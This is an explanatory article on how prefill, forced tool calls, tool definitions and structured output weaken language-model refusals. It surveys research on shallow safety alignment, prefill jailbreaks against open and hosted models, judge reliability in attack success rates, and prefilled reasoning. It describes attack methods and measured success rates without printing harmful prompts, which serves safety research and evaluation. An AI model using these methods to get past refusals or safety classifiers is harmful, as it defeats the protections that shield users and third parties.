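# Control over an AI agent's output format as a security weakness

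## What can a caller control about the form of a model's output?

A large language model is a program that continues text. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to their models through an API, an interface that lets a developer's software send requests and receive replies. In a hosted API, the model runs on the company's servers and outsiders can use only the options the company exposes. Other developers publish open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. Either kind of model can drive an AI agent, a program that passes the model's output to other software to look things up, send messages or change files.

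Software that processes a model's output needs it in a predictable form. Model APIs therefore let the caller (whoever sends the request and sets its options) fix part of the output in advance: its first words, the function it must name, or the fields it must contain. Developers use these controls every day, but the controls can interfere with refusals. Developers also train models to decline harmful requests, and models usually do so in a sentence at the start of the reply. A caller who has already fixed the start of the reply may have left no room for that sentence.

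### One token at a time

Models work in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues (2024), in *From Decoding to Meta-Generation*, a survey of generation methods, write the probability of a whole reply y to a prompt x as a product with one factor for each token:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | y₁, x) × … × p(y_T | y₁ … y_T₋₁, x)

The software runs the network once to get each factor. The network outputs a score (a "logit") for every token in its vocabulary, and the software turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by their total. It then picks one token, either at random according to those probabilities or by taking the most likely one, appends it to the text and runs the network again.

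The formula does not depend on who wrote the earlier tokens. If the caller supplies the first k tokens of the reply, the first k factors no longer apply. The model samples only from the remaining factors, which depend on the caller's tokens exactly as they would on the same tokens written by the model. This is true even if the model would have had only a one-in-a-million chance of opening that way. It matters for refusals because safety training seems to act most strongly on a reply's first few tokens.

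A chat is also just a sequence of tokens, according to *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, the company that maintains the Transformers library for running models. The caller sends a list of messages, each labelled with a role: "system" for standing instructions, "user" for the person asking, and "assistant" for the model. A chat template, which comes with the model, turns the list into a single sequence and inserts special tokens, which are reserved for marking where each message starts and whose it is. Two chat models built on the same base model can use quite different markers, and a model performs far worse with the wrong ones. Many templates end the sequence with a marker that opens the assistant's turn. Without it, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it.

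### A weather lookup from request to answer

A tool call is model output in a set format that names a function and its arguments so that software can run the function. Hugging Face's *Tool use* shows a complete, harmless example, using a small and now old model only for illustration.

The caller starts with a system message, which tells the model that it answers weather queries and should use the local unit, and a user message, which asks for the temperature in Paris. The caller also sends a tool definition, which contains the name get_current_temperature, a line about what the function does, and a description of its two arguments, location and unit. The library builds this definition from the function's signature and comments and ignores the code inside, which in this example returns 22 for every city. So the caller sets the model's instructions and the list of tools it is given before the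 model produces any output.

The template then flattens the messages and the definition into one sequence and opens the assistant's turn. At this point, a caller can write the first words of the reply, or a hosted API can force the model to begin with a tool call.

The model now generates an opening tag, a short object in JSON (a common text format for labelled data), a closing tag and the special token that ends the message. The object gives the function's name, the location "Paris, France" and the unit "celsius". The user mentioned neither France nor Celsius, so the model filled them in from context. It generates all of this one token at a time, like any other text. The caller could have constrained the output further with a schema, for instance one that permits only two values for the unit.

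A tool call has no effect outside the model until the caller's software finds the tags, parses the object and runs the function. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states that the model "never runs anything on its own". Anthropic's servers run a few tools, such as web search, but most tool calls go to the developer's own code. The model never sees that code, only the caller's description of the tool. A caller who wants the text of the arguments can read it directly from the reply, even if no working function exists under that name.

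The result, "22", goes back into the list as a message with the role "tool". The caller sends the longer list, the template flattens it again, and the model writes that the temperature in Paris is 22°C. The caller can also control the format of this answer. An agent repeats the cycle as long as the model keeps producing tool calls. Each result enters the same token sequence as the instructions, so a tool that fetches a web page adds text written by a stranger to that sequence.

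### The four features

**Prefill** is text that the caller writes as the start of the model's reply, which the model then continues. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, part of the documentation for its 2024 models, recommended prefill for skipping preambles and for keeping a character consistent in role-play. Prefilling a single opening brace made the model go straight to a JSON object. With open-weight models, the software leaves off the token that would end the assistant's message, and the model continues from there. Many recent models write out their reasoning in a separate block before they answer, and Hugging Face lets a caller prefill either part. Prefilling the answer closes the reasoning block before the model has written anything in it, while prefilling the reasoning leaves the block open for the model to continue. Claude models from version 4.6 on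 no longer accept prefill, according to Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), a release note from a maker of agent software.

**Tool-choice settings** govern whether the model has to call a tool. The two large American providers offer nearly the same set, as Anthropic's *Define tools* and OpenAI's *Function calling* describe it:

| Effect on the reply | Anthropic's setting | OpenAI's setting |
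|---|---|---|
| Prose or a tool call, as the model's output happens to go | auto | auto |
| At least one call, to any of the tools | any | required |
| A call to one named tool | tool, plus the name | function, plus the name |
| No tool calls | none | none |

The two middle rows are forced tool calls. They suit a program that cannot use prose, such as one that files every incoming email as a database record. OpenAI also lets the caller restrict a request to a subset of the listed tools. According to Anthropic, its API forces a call by prefilling the assistant's message so that the reply opens inside a tool call. The model cannot write an explanation first, even if the prompt asks for one, and it also skips its reasoning block. A forced call on that API is therefore a kind of prefill whose wording the provider has chosen. Several of Anthropic's newest models no longer support forced calls.

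**Tool definitions** consist of a name, a description and a schema for the arguments. The model reads them as text, although they look like configuration. Anthropic builds a system prompt from the definitions and the caller's instructions, and OpenAI injects the definitions into the system message in a syntax the model has seen in training. Both companies urge developers to write them at length. Anthropic calls detailed descriptions by far the most important factor in how well tools work, and suggests at least three or four sentences for each tool. A caller can therefore put a lot of free text in a privileged position, even when the setting is auto and the model doesn't have to call a tool.

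**Structured output** makes the model's answer fit a schema that the caller supplies. One example in Anthropic's *Structured outputs* takes an email from a sales prospect and returns the prospect's name, address, plan of interest, and whether they want a demonstration. Others extract line items from an invoice or sort customer feedback into categories. An example in OpenAI's *Structured outputs* returns a mathematics tutor's steps separately, so that an app can display them one by one. Asking for JSON in the prompt usually works, but a missing field or a stray comma can break the program that reads it. Structured output guarantees the format through constrained decoding, in which the software blocks every token that the schema does not allow at each step of generation. Both companies can also constrain the arguments of a tool call this way, and OpenAI lets callers supply their own grammar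 for the text sent to certain tools.

### Where a refusal normally goes

A refusal is a reply in which the model declines to do what the request asks. It is ordinarily free text that opens with an apology or a plain "I can't help with that", perhaps followed by a reason. Early research on attacks assumed this pattern. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) recounts that those studies often counted an attack as successful if the reply did not begin with a phrase from a fixed list of refusals. This is indirect evidence that refusals usually come first, since the method would have been useless if they had commonly appeared midway through a reply.

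A written refusal doesn't fit in a field meant for a temperature, so providers handle refusals separately. OpenAI returns them in their own field because they may not match the caller's schema. Anthropic lets a refusal take precedence over the schema and labels the response with the stop reason "refusal". Both methods deliver a refusal once the model has produced one, but neither company's guide gives a figure for how often a model does so while the software is blocking tokens.

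In a harmless version of the same problem, OpenAI warns that a model will try to fill the schema even when the input is unrelated to it, and may invent values to do so. For example, a program that extracts calendar events may return a meeting that nobody arranged when it is given a poem. OpenAI advises developers to tell the model what to return in such cases, such as empty fields. Developers need to build in a way to indicate that the schema does not apply because the required format removes the model's usual way of saying so.

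Hosted providers also run safety classifiers, separate systems that check for content that breaks the provider's rules and can refuse a request even when the output format leaves the model no room to decline. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* lists a refusal by such a classifier as an ordinary outcome of a request. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, the classifiers have been able to cut off a reply partway through since the Claude 4 models. An experiment on a model without these classifiers can therefore find a weakness that appears less often, or not at all, in a hosted product built on the same model.

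### Who is attacking whom

Published attacks on output format involve three quite different situations, and a number from one says little about the others.

The caller may be an attacker who has an ordinary API account and uses the request options to get harmful text. This person controls the messages, the tool definitions and whatever format settings the provider exposes. The provider is the defender and can withdraw an option, add a classifier or close the account.

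The caller may instead be honest, and the attacker may be an outsider who cannot set any request option but can write text that the agent will read, such as a web page or a tool result. The outsider usually wants the agent to take an action, such as forwarding a file or buying the wrong thing. The likely victims are the caller and the agent's users. An outsider cannot turn on forced tool calls or submit a schema, so a high success rate for attacks that need those settings doesn't measure this danger. Developers can also add defenses against an outsider, which would be pointless if the developer were the attacker.

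Finally, a user may run open weights on their own machine. They assemble the token sequence directly, so they can prefill anything, and they can block any token at any step. The provider's API restrictions do not apply, and classifiers run only if the user chooses to run them.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give a formal reason for keeping such cases apart. They define a threat model by three components: the criterion for success, the distribution of harmful goals, and the conditions under which the attacker works, including resources and information. Success rates measured under different threat models estimate different quantities. They exclude attacks that need access to the weights from their analysis because, they say, these need a different setup.

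### Attack success rate

Nearly all of the evidence on these attacks comes as an attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests for which an attack obtains the harmful output, as scored by a judge. The judge may be a person, a list of phrases or another model. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, write out the usual definition for n requests with up to K attempts at each:

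ASR = (number of requests for which at least one attempt passes the judge) ÷ n

The choice of judge can change an attack's measured success rate almost completely. Nguyen and colleagues translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic and gave them to three open-weight models, two of them from 2023. A judge that counted any reply without a refusal phrase as a success found 144 successes in 150 cases (96.0%). A language model that scored how specific and convincing the answers were counted 4 (2.7%). The researchers read one model's 50 final replies and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

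Language-model judges do better, though unevenly. Mu ran six common judges on the same human-labelled replies. On a set that left out outright refusals, one widely used judge had a precision of 64.7%, so more than a third of the replies it judged successful attacks were labelled failures by people. The best of the six wrongly judged 3.9% of the failed attacks in that set successful.

Two systems' scores may not be comparable even if the judge is equally accurate on both. If the true success rate is α, the expected score is TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α), where TPR is the share of real successes the judge recognises and FPR is the share of failures it wrongly counts as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both have a true rate of 50% and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. The first system scores 46% because the judge has a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of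 0.16 on it. The second scores 60%, with a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.30, so it looks clearly less safe even though the true rates are equal.

The number of attempts also matters. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that an attack that works once in a hundred tries will succeed at least once in 90 independent tries about 60% of the time. They also sent 50 unaltered harmful requests to Llama 2, a model from 2023. With one attempt per request, neither of the two judges described above recorded a success. With 100 attempts per request, the phrase list counted 100% of the requests as successes and the model judge counted 50%. The 50% may well be too high, because some of the replies were incoherent or off topic, and judging a hundred replies per request gives a judge many chances to record a success by mistake.

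Test sets differ just as much. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed 160 supposedly harmful prompts that Chu and colleagues had written for a large comparison of attacks, and found a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten prompts about political activities, they judged that one would clearly break OpenAI's policy if answered, seven were borderline, and two were plainly allowed. It isn't wrong for a model to answer questions like these, but each answer still raises its score.

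Attacks on output format are especially prone to the first of these problems. A reply that must start as a tool call or a JSON object will rarely begin with an apology, whatever follows. A judge that checks only for an opening refusal phrase would therefore count nearly all such replies as successful attacks, even those with empty fields.

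## Why does writing the start of a reply weaken refusal?

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) introduced the term "shallow alignment" for safety training whose effect is concentrated in the first few tokens of a reply. They argue that this training teaches a model to open its reply to a harmful request with a refusal, but barely changes what the model would write after any other opening. A caller who uses prefill writes a different opening, so the training has little effect on how the model continues.

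### A worked example

A reply's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. Training can therefore make a harmful reply very unlikely by lowering only the first token's probability. Qi and colleagues give the extreme case, in which the first token has probability 0 and every later token has probability 1. Such a model never produces the reply on its own, but always produces it if someone else writes the first token.

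A milder case with invented numbers is closer to real models. Suppose a publisher trains a chatbot not to give away the ending of a detective novel. Asked for the ending, the chatbot starts a refusal with probability 0.98 and always finishes a refusal it has started. Otherwise it opens agreeably, and after an agreeable opening it changes course and refuses with probability 0.05. Overall:

p(refusal) = 0.98 + 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.981

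If the caller writes the agreeable opening, the chance that the chatbot still keeps the murderer secret is only 0.05. The chance that it reveals the murderer rises from 0.019 to 0.95, a factor of fifty, without any change to the model.

Ordinary testing would hardly show this weakness. Suppose a second chatbot also starts a refusal 98% of the time, but still refuses in 90% of cases after an agreeable opening, so its overall refusal rate is 0.98 + 0.02 × 0.90 = 0.998. A tester who only asks the question sees refusal rates of 98.1% and 99.8% and might reasonably call the two chatbots equally safe, although with prefill the rates are 5% and 90%.

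### What Qi and colleagues measured

Qi and colleagues compared chat models with their base models, which have learned to predict text but have had no safety training. They tested two pairs, built on Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, with 330 harmful requests from the HEx-PHI benchmark. Both pairs are now old, so the numbers don't describe current models, but later groups have found the same pattern in newer ones.

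Their main measurement was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models at each position k of a reply y to a request x:

D_k = Σ_v p_chat(v | x, y₁ … y_k₋₁) × log [ p_chat(v | x, y₁ … y_k₋₁) ÷ p_base(v | x, y₁ … y_k₋₁) ]

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. D_k is zero when the two models give identical probabilities for the next token, and it grows as those probabilities diverge. Qi and colleagues ran both models over the same harmful answers, obtained from a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5 Turbo. The divergence was much larger over the first few tokens than over later ones. So once a harmful answer is under way, the chat model's predictions are close to those of a model with no safety training.

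Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with one of two stock refusal phrases in 96.1% of its replies to the harmful requests, and the Gemma chat model opened with a single phrase in 96.7%. When Qi and colleagues began the base models' replies with a refusal, the rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4% for Llama, depending on the phrase, and from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1% for Gemma. A base model already tends to continue a refusal once it has begun, so training can make the model look safe just by making the opening likely.

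Qi and colleagues also tested prefill directly on Llama-2-7B-Chat by supplying the first tokens of a harmful answer. The attack success rate was 42.1% with 5 tokens, 51.5% with 10, 56.1% with 20 and 57.0% with 40. Most of the effect comes from the first five tokens, as the explanation predicts. Much of the remaining 43% at 40 tokens is probably unrelated to refusal, because the base model's own rate was only 68.6%. Better evidence comes from training the model to recover from harmful openings, which cut the rate at 40 tokens to 4.5%.

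Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the chat model (trained it further on new examples) on 100 harmful question-and-answer pairs. Its predictions changed most at the first few positions of the answer, and six update steps raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%.

### Why training leaves the later tokens alone

Qi and colleagues offer two reasons, one for each common stage of training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates replies written by people, and nobody naturally writes half a harmful answer and then a refusal. In reinforcement learning, the model is scored on its own replies. Once it reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never generates a harmful opening, so training rarely penalizes it for continuing one.

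These explanations rely on gaps in the training data, so they do not obviously apply to direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method that trains on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. A rejected reply can be a complete harmful answer, so the training data can include harmful text well past the start of a reply. Two later papers look for the cause in the training process instead.

*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) argues that the training signal weakens over the course of a reply. Early tokens influence every token after them, so the parameters that produce them receive updates from many terms of the loss, while a late token contributes mainly to its own term. Safety training therefore starts to change the model's preferences throughout the reply, but the change remains incomplete in the later part. On Llama-3.1-8B,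 a newer model than those Qi and colleagues used, the KL divergence fell from about 1.8 at the start of a reply to about 0.5 later.

Bach and colleagues locate incomplete learning by counting "base-favored tokens", which are tokens that the base model rates as more probable than the chat model does. In harmful contexts they found about 45 such tokens at the earliest positions and 35 from position 15 on, compared with 30 and 25 in harmless contexts. Most were punctuation, formatting and common words. The count is a rather awkward measure of incomplete learning because probabilities add up to one, so any difference between two models leaves some tokens that the base model favours. It was also highest at the start of the reply, where training had changed the model most. Bach and colleagues attribute the high early count to competition between old and new preferences, but it could equally reflect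 only how much the two models differ.

The intervention is more convincing. At each step, it lowered the scores of tokens the base model favored in proportion to the gap between the two models, which pushed the chat model further from its base. With four prefilled tokens, the attack success rate on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell from 47.5% to 0.2%, while results on most general benchmarks changed by a point or two. The models must therefore have some safety-relevant difference at later positions, but it is normally too small to decide the outcome.

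*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) offers a rival account. It argues that the more predictable a token already is, the less training changes its score. In standard training, the push on the correct token's score is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. If the target is a refusal and the base model gives its first token a probability of 0.02, the push is 0.98. After a few words of refusal, the next token may have a probability of 0.97, and the push is then only 0.03. The base model can already finish a refusal once it has begun, so it has little left to learn after the opening. A harmful reply also becomes predictable once it has begun, so this account covers DPO as well.

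Lyu and colleagues state this idea as a theorem. If the base model gives each later token of a training reply a probability above 1 − ε, the gradient of the next-token probabilities at those positions is smaller than C√(2ε), where C bounds how strongly the scores respond to the parameters. Under further smoothness conditions and with small enough steps, the model's predictions at later positions stay close to the base model's throughout training. However, on 256 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal and a harmful reply, two Llama base models gave later tokens an average probability of around 0.5, well below what the theorem assumes. At ε = 0.5 the bound is C, which doesn't restrict the gradient. Lyu and colleagues accept that their measurements support only a weaker version of the assumption. The theorem therefore shows how shallow alignment can arise, but doesn't prove that it arose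 this way in any particular model.

### From open weights to a hosted API

The attack was in use before it was explained. Vega, Chaudhary and colleagues (2023), in *Bypassing the Safety Training of Open-Source LLMs with Priming Attacks*, pointed out that most attacks of the time assumed a fixed input format in which the attacker could change only the user's message. Anyone who runs an open-weights model can also write part of the model's reply. Other attacks influenced the reply indirectly, by searching for text to add to the prompt that would make the model likely to begin by agreeing. That search could take an hour or two per request. Vega and colleagues instead had a second model write each opening, which took about a second.

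One study compared three conditions on 485 harmful requests: no attack, a short agreeable opening, and a longer "priming" text that broke off mid-sentence, where the researchers expected a model to find it hard to turn back. On Llama-2-7B, the success rates by human rating were 0.41% with no attack, 35.32% with the short opening and 90.89% with the longer text. The longer text added little on Vicuna, a model with weaker safety training. For the 7B version, the success rates were 85.36% with the short opening and 85.57% with the longer text, according to Llama Guard, a classifier for harmful content.

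These rates depend heavily on the judge. Llama Guard put the priming attack's success rate on Llama-2-7B at only 66.19%, because it classed many harmful replies as safe, apparently when they contained an apology somewhere. But a single author did the human rating, and counted any reply with some harmful content as a success. Vega and colleagues also noticed that successful replies were often very general or possibly wrong.

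The provider of a hosted API can block this attack by not letting callers write any part of the model's turn, but Anthropic's API let them write the start of it, a feature called prefill. In *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024) used prefill against Claude models from 2.0 to 3.5 Sonnet. They combined it with a prompt template written to discourage refusal, and tried again when an attempt failed. They reported success on all 50 harmful requests for every model they attacked this way, with GPT-4 as the judge.

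The template and the repeated attempts contributed to that 100% as well as the prefill. Claude 2.1 took up to 100 restarts, and Andriushchenko and colleagues flagged several replies that GPT-4 had wrongly counted as successes. A comparison within the same experiments gives a better indication of the prefill's effect. When they replaced the prefill with a text suffix optimised against GPT-4, the success rate was 0% on Claude 3 Opus but 98% on Claude 3 Haiku, so the attack on Haiku did not need a prefill.

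*No Free Lunch for Defending Against Prefilling Attack by In-Context Learning* (2024) notes that models such as Llama-3.1 could reject every attempt with some popular prompt attacks and still be extremely vulnerable to prefill. Bach and colleagues later measured prefill success rates of 90.1% on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 85.9% on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and 96.1% on Qwen-3-8B, a model from 2025, but only 23.0% on the much older Llama-2-7B-Chat. Earlier studies of that model had found higher rates, up to 57.0% for Qi and colleagues and 66.19% or 90.89% for Vega and colleagues. Differences in openings, requests and judges can therefore shift a result by tens of percentage points.

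### Six hosted models in 2025

*Prefill-Based Jailbreak* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2025), the most systematic early test on hosted APIs, separates the effect of prefill from the effect of its wording. The researchers sent 520 harmful requests from the AdvBench benchmark to six models whose APIs accepted prefill. They tried two kinds of opening: a fixed one, which was the same generic phrase for every request, and an optimised one. To optimise the opening, a second language model read the target's reply after each failure and wrote a new opening, until a judge model recorded a success or the attempts ran out.

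The experiment also had two controls. One put irrelevant text at the start of the model's reply, and the other left the reply empty but asked in the prompt for an agreeable opening. The table gives attack success rates in percent, as scored by a language model.

| Target model | Opening requested in the prompt | Irrelevant prefill | Fixed prefill | Optimised prefill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.57 | 4.42 | 57.11 | 99.61 |
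| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.38 | 6.15 | 48.65 | 87.83 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro Experimental | 0.19 | 1.92 | 36.53 | 85.27 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.15 | 7.88 | 90.96 | 99.23 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.38 | 1.15 | 4.03 | 12.23 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.77 | 3.46 | 12.11 | 22.69 |

Asking the model for an agreeable opening had almost no effect, because it could still decline to write one. When the opening was already placed in the reply, the model could not decline to write it. In the worked example, asking corresponds to the whole product, and placing the opening corresponds to the later factors alone. The irrelevant prefill shows that the inserted text also has to point towards an answer.

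The two right-hand columns are not directly comparable because a fixed opening is tried once, while the optimised rate counts a success at any point in a series of attempts. Li and colleagues also scored replies by searching them for listed strings, and the results could differ widely from those of a model judge. For the fixed opening on Gemini 2.0 Flash, string matching gave 66.35% and the model judge gave 48.65%.

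Claude was the exception, and its replies to optimised prefills often stopped after a few words. Li and colleagues took this as a possible sign of a separate system that cuts off harmful text. If so, the low success rates may reflect that system as much as the model's own training. The rates were much higher when prefill was combined with another attack. An existing attack that rewrites the request and embeds it in a scenario succeeded alone on 63.65% of requests to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and on 85.77% with an optimised prefill. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, adding the prefill raised the rate from 37.69% to 76.92%. This fits the earlier result on Claude, where Andriushchenko and colleagues had also paired prefill with a special prompt. These findings don't apply to the newer Claude models that no longer accept prefill.

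### Is depth the right description?

Calling refusal "shallow" implies that it acts as a barrier near the start of the reply, and that an attacker only has to get past it. Some later results are consistent with this. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares standard DPO with staged training that suppresses unsafe tokens more strongly. Between token positions 20 and 100, average suppression on the paper's measure was 3.3 with standard DPO and 9.0 with staged training, and the staged models also resisted prefill better. But staged training strengthened suppression at the start of the reply too, so the comparison can't show that deeper suppression caused the improvement.

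Other results fit this explanation less well. Lyu and colleagues found that harmful text can redirect a model even after a long refusal. More than 75% of such attempts succeeded on Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-2-9b-it, both from 2024 or earlier. If the only problem were an unprotected stretch after the opening, a long refusal should have held. It seems instead that a model tends to continue whatever text comes immediately before, wherever it appears in the reply.

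*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) examines the internal activations of small open models when prefill succeeds. A simple classifier trained on these activations can tell whether a model represents a request as harmful. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, an agreeable prefill cut the refusal rate from 100% to 3%. Yet the classifier gave the requests that the model now answered an average harm score of 0.975, compared with 0.966 for requests it refused without prefill and 0.055 for harmless ones. This result is partly guaranteed, because the model processes the request before the reply, so prefill cannot change what it computed while reading the request. But the result still rules out the idea that the model complies because it has failed to recognise the harm.

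*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) adds that a model's internal signal of harm persists far into a harmful reply and is easiest to read if one inserts the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn.

Kwon tested whether the signal fails to produce a refusal because the prefill disables a safety mechanism or because the model is just continuing text. The test cut the early reply's attention to the prefill. Attention is the process by which a model draws on earlier tokens when it computes the next one. Refusals rose from 3% to 24%, whereas cutting an equal amount of attention to other tokens left them at 1%. Kwon then made the same cut in the base model, which has no safety training to disable. The share of replies with harmful content fell from 64% to 25%, and stayed at 64% in the control. A 7B base model gave similar results. So the prefill's influence is mostly ordinary text continuation,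 and safety training mainly determines what the model does once that influence is removed. However, cutting attention restored only a quarter of refusals, so other pathways must also contribute to the effect.

In the same experiments, the critical region spanned more than one token. Kwon added the internal signal for "harmful" back into different parts of the reply. Adding it over the prefill and roughly the first seven generated tokens restored refusal in 42% of cases, about as many as adding it everywhere (41%). Adding it only to the second half restored refusal in 6%, even at double strength, and adding it to a single token at the start did so in 9%. The intervention also worked better on short prefills, restoring refusal in 86% of cases after a one-word prefill but in at most 12% after a long, committal one.

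These are small models, and Kwon detected refusals by searching for set phrases. Although 97% of the attacked replies contained no refusal phrase, a separate check found harmful instructions in only about half. Kwon also repeated the basic attack on larger models, where refusals fell from 98% to 24% on a 7B model and from 100% to 15% on a 14B one.

In one of Kwon's controls, the reply to a harmful request began with an agreeable offer to write a poem. The model almost never refused, but it produced no harmful instructions either. An opening can therefore prevent a refusal without producing the content an attacker wants, which may also explain why irrelevant prefills did so poorly on the hosted models.

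### Models that reason before they answer

A reasoning model's chain of thought gives it more room to reconsider before it answers. Its probability of refusing a request x is an average over all the reasoning r it might write:

p(refusal | x) = Σ_r p(r | x) × p(refusal | x, r)

A caller who can prefill the reasoning can influence the chain of thought that the model answers from. The effect on refusal depends on how strongly the reasoning determines whether the model refuses. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, measured this on four open models by sampling five chains of thought for each of 1,946 requests, then five answers for each chain. Answers from the same chain varied much less than answers from different chains. In GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model explicitly trained to reason about safety rules, the reasoning almost completely determined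 the outcome.

Yamaguchi and colleagues tested where the decision to comply or refuse forms by regenerating the rest of the output from successively later sentences. They used 32 requests per model on which different chains of reasoning had led to opposite outcomes. In a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained to imitate its output), the first sentence of reasoning often determined the outcome. For one request, two opening sentences with almost the same meaning led to average compliance scores of 0.98 and 0.00 over 15 runs each, on a scale from 0 to 1. A second model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored 1.00 and 0.13 after the same sentences. The decision formed more gradually in GPT-OSS-20B. So a distilled model can have the same weakness at the start of its reasoning instead of the start of its answer. The result may not hold for requests that a model refuses every time, because the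 researchers chose requests with mixed outcomes.

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, prefilled the models' reasoning. They took the first 200 words of reasoning that the least safe of five DeepSeek-distilled models had written about each of 313 harmful requests, and had the other four continue from there. The share of safe final answers fell by 36.4% on average, from about 58% to 37%. Reasoning from the safest of the five had the opposite effect, raising the least safe model's share of safe answers from 14.01% to 51.12%.

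For Qwen3-4B-Thinking, which comes from a different family, the share of requests answered safely dropped from 95.21% to 76.68% after 200 words of unsafe reasoning, and to 84.35% with reasoning from the "safest" donor. That donor scored only 72.20% itself, so Qwen was probably continuing from worse reasoning than its own in both cases. Prefilled reasoning weakens refusal here, but much less than a prefilled answer does in many of the experiments above.

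Peng and colleagues suspect that the cause is how developers train reasoning models. The reward usually depends only on the final answer, and the model works from its own reasoning, so it gets little practice at recovering from a bad start written by someone else. Qi and colleagues made a similar point about reinforcement learning in ordinary chat models.

A model that can reason about safety may do so too late to prevent a harmful reply. When Bach and colleagues prefilled Qwen-3-8B's replies to 384 harmful requests, the model discussed safety in 145 replies, but 136 of those were still harmful. The discussion typically came after the harmful content. Results also vary with the model and with where the prefill is placed. In *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (2026), prefilling the reasoning of GPT-OSS 120B succeeded on 25% of requests, while another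 prefill strategy succeeded on at least 99%.

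## What happens when an agent must begin with a tool call?

A caller can control how a reply begins, without writing any of it, by requiring the model to answer with a tool call. The reply then starts inside the call, so the model can't refuse where it usually would. Two 2024 studies measured the effect on GPT-4o, with very different results. In one, forcing a call raised the model's score on harmful tasks from 48.4% to 57.7%. In the other, an attack succeeded on 98% of requests with a forced call and on 2% without one.

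### How a provider forces the call

Anthropic's API forces a tool call by prefilling the start of the model's response. Under the "tool" setting the model writes only the arguments, while under "any" it also chooses the tool.

In a harmless example from Anthropic's guide, a user asks Claude for the weather and time in San Francisco. Claude first writes that it will help check, then calls the weather tool. If the caller forces the tool call, Claude omits that first sentence. Anthropic says its testing shows that this should not reduce performance, but the guide gives no figures for refusals, and a refusal such as "I can't help with that" would have appeared in the same place as the omitted sentence.

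A forced tool call also removes the model's reasoning. In 2025, Anthropic's API returned an error if a request combined a forced call with extended thinking, the company's name for reasoning before the answer. The current API still does so when the caller turns on thinking manually. Models that think by default, such as Claude Opus 5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, accept a forced call and skip the thinking. Yamaguchi and colleagues found that in one open model the reasoning almost completely determined whether it refused, so losing the reasoning could matter more than losing a sentence of prose.

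A developer who wants the explanation as well as the call can leave the setting on auto and name the tool in the prompt, as Anthropic suggests. The model will then usually make the call, but it can still decline.

A little algebra shows which models a forced call should affect most. Suppose that, for a given request, a model refuses in prose with probability q before making any call. Otherwise it starts a call, and then still backs out with probability s. The two settings give:

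p(refusal, auto) = q + (1 − q) × s

p(refusal, forced) = s

Forcing the agent to begin with a tool call raises the chance that it carries out a harmful request by q × (1 − s), where q is the chance that it would have refused at the outset and s is the chance that it stops after the first call. The increase is largest for a model that nearly always refuses at the outset but rarely refuses later. It is zero for a model that never refuses at the outset, and small for one that reliably stops after the first call.

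### What the model can still do

When a caller forces a tool call, the model still chooses what to write in any free-text argument. Suppose the chatbot that must keep the ending of a detective novel secret has a tool that posts plot summaries and takes a single text argument. If the caller forces a call to this tool, the chatbot can write in the argument that it won't reveal the ending, leave the text empty, or post a summary that stops before the last chapter. If the chatbot has several tools and the caller uses the "any" setting, it can call a harmless one first. It also gets another turn after the tool returns its result, and can then refuse in ordinary prose unless the caller forces a tool call on that turn too.

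An agent that must begin with a tool call can put an apology in the argument, leave the text empty, or refuse on the next turn, but none of these is as good as an ordinary refusal. The developer's program receives a well-formed call and may post the apology as if it were a summary. Models also tend to invent values for required fields, as OpenAI warns, so the agent may fill in the text instead of leaving it empty. A refusal on the next turn comes too late if the first call has already sent an email, or if the caller only wanted the text in the argument.

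### Harmful tasks with several steps

*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark of openly malicious requests to agents. It has 110 hand-written base tasks, ten in each of 11 categories such as fraud and harassment. Each task has a detailed and an open-ended version, and each version comes both with and without a hint that names the first function to call, which makes 440 tasks. A task needs between two and eight tools, usually in a particular order, because later steps depend on what earlier ones return. The tools are simulated and have no effect outside the test. Every harmful task also has a harmless version on the same topic, which shows how well the model can do the work when it has no reason to refuse.

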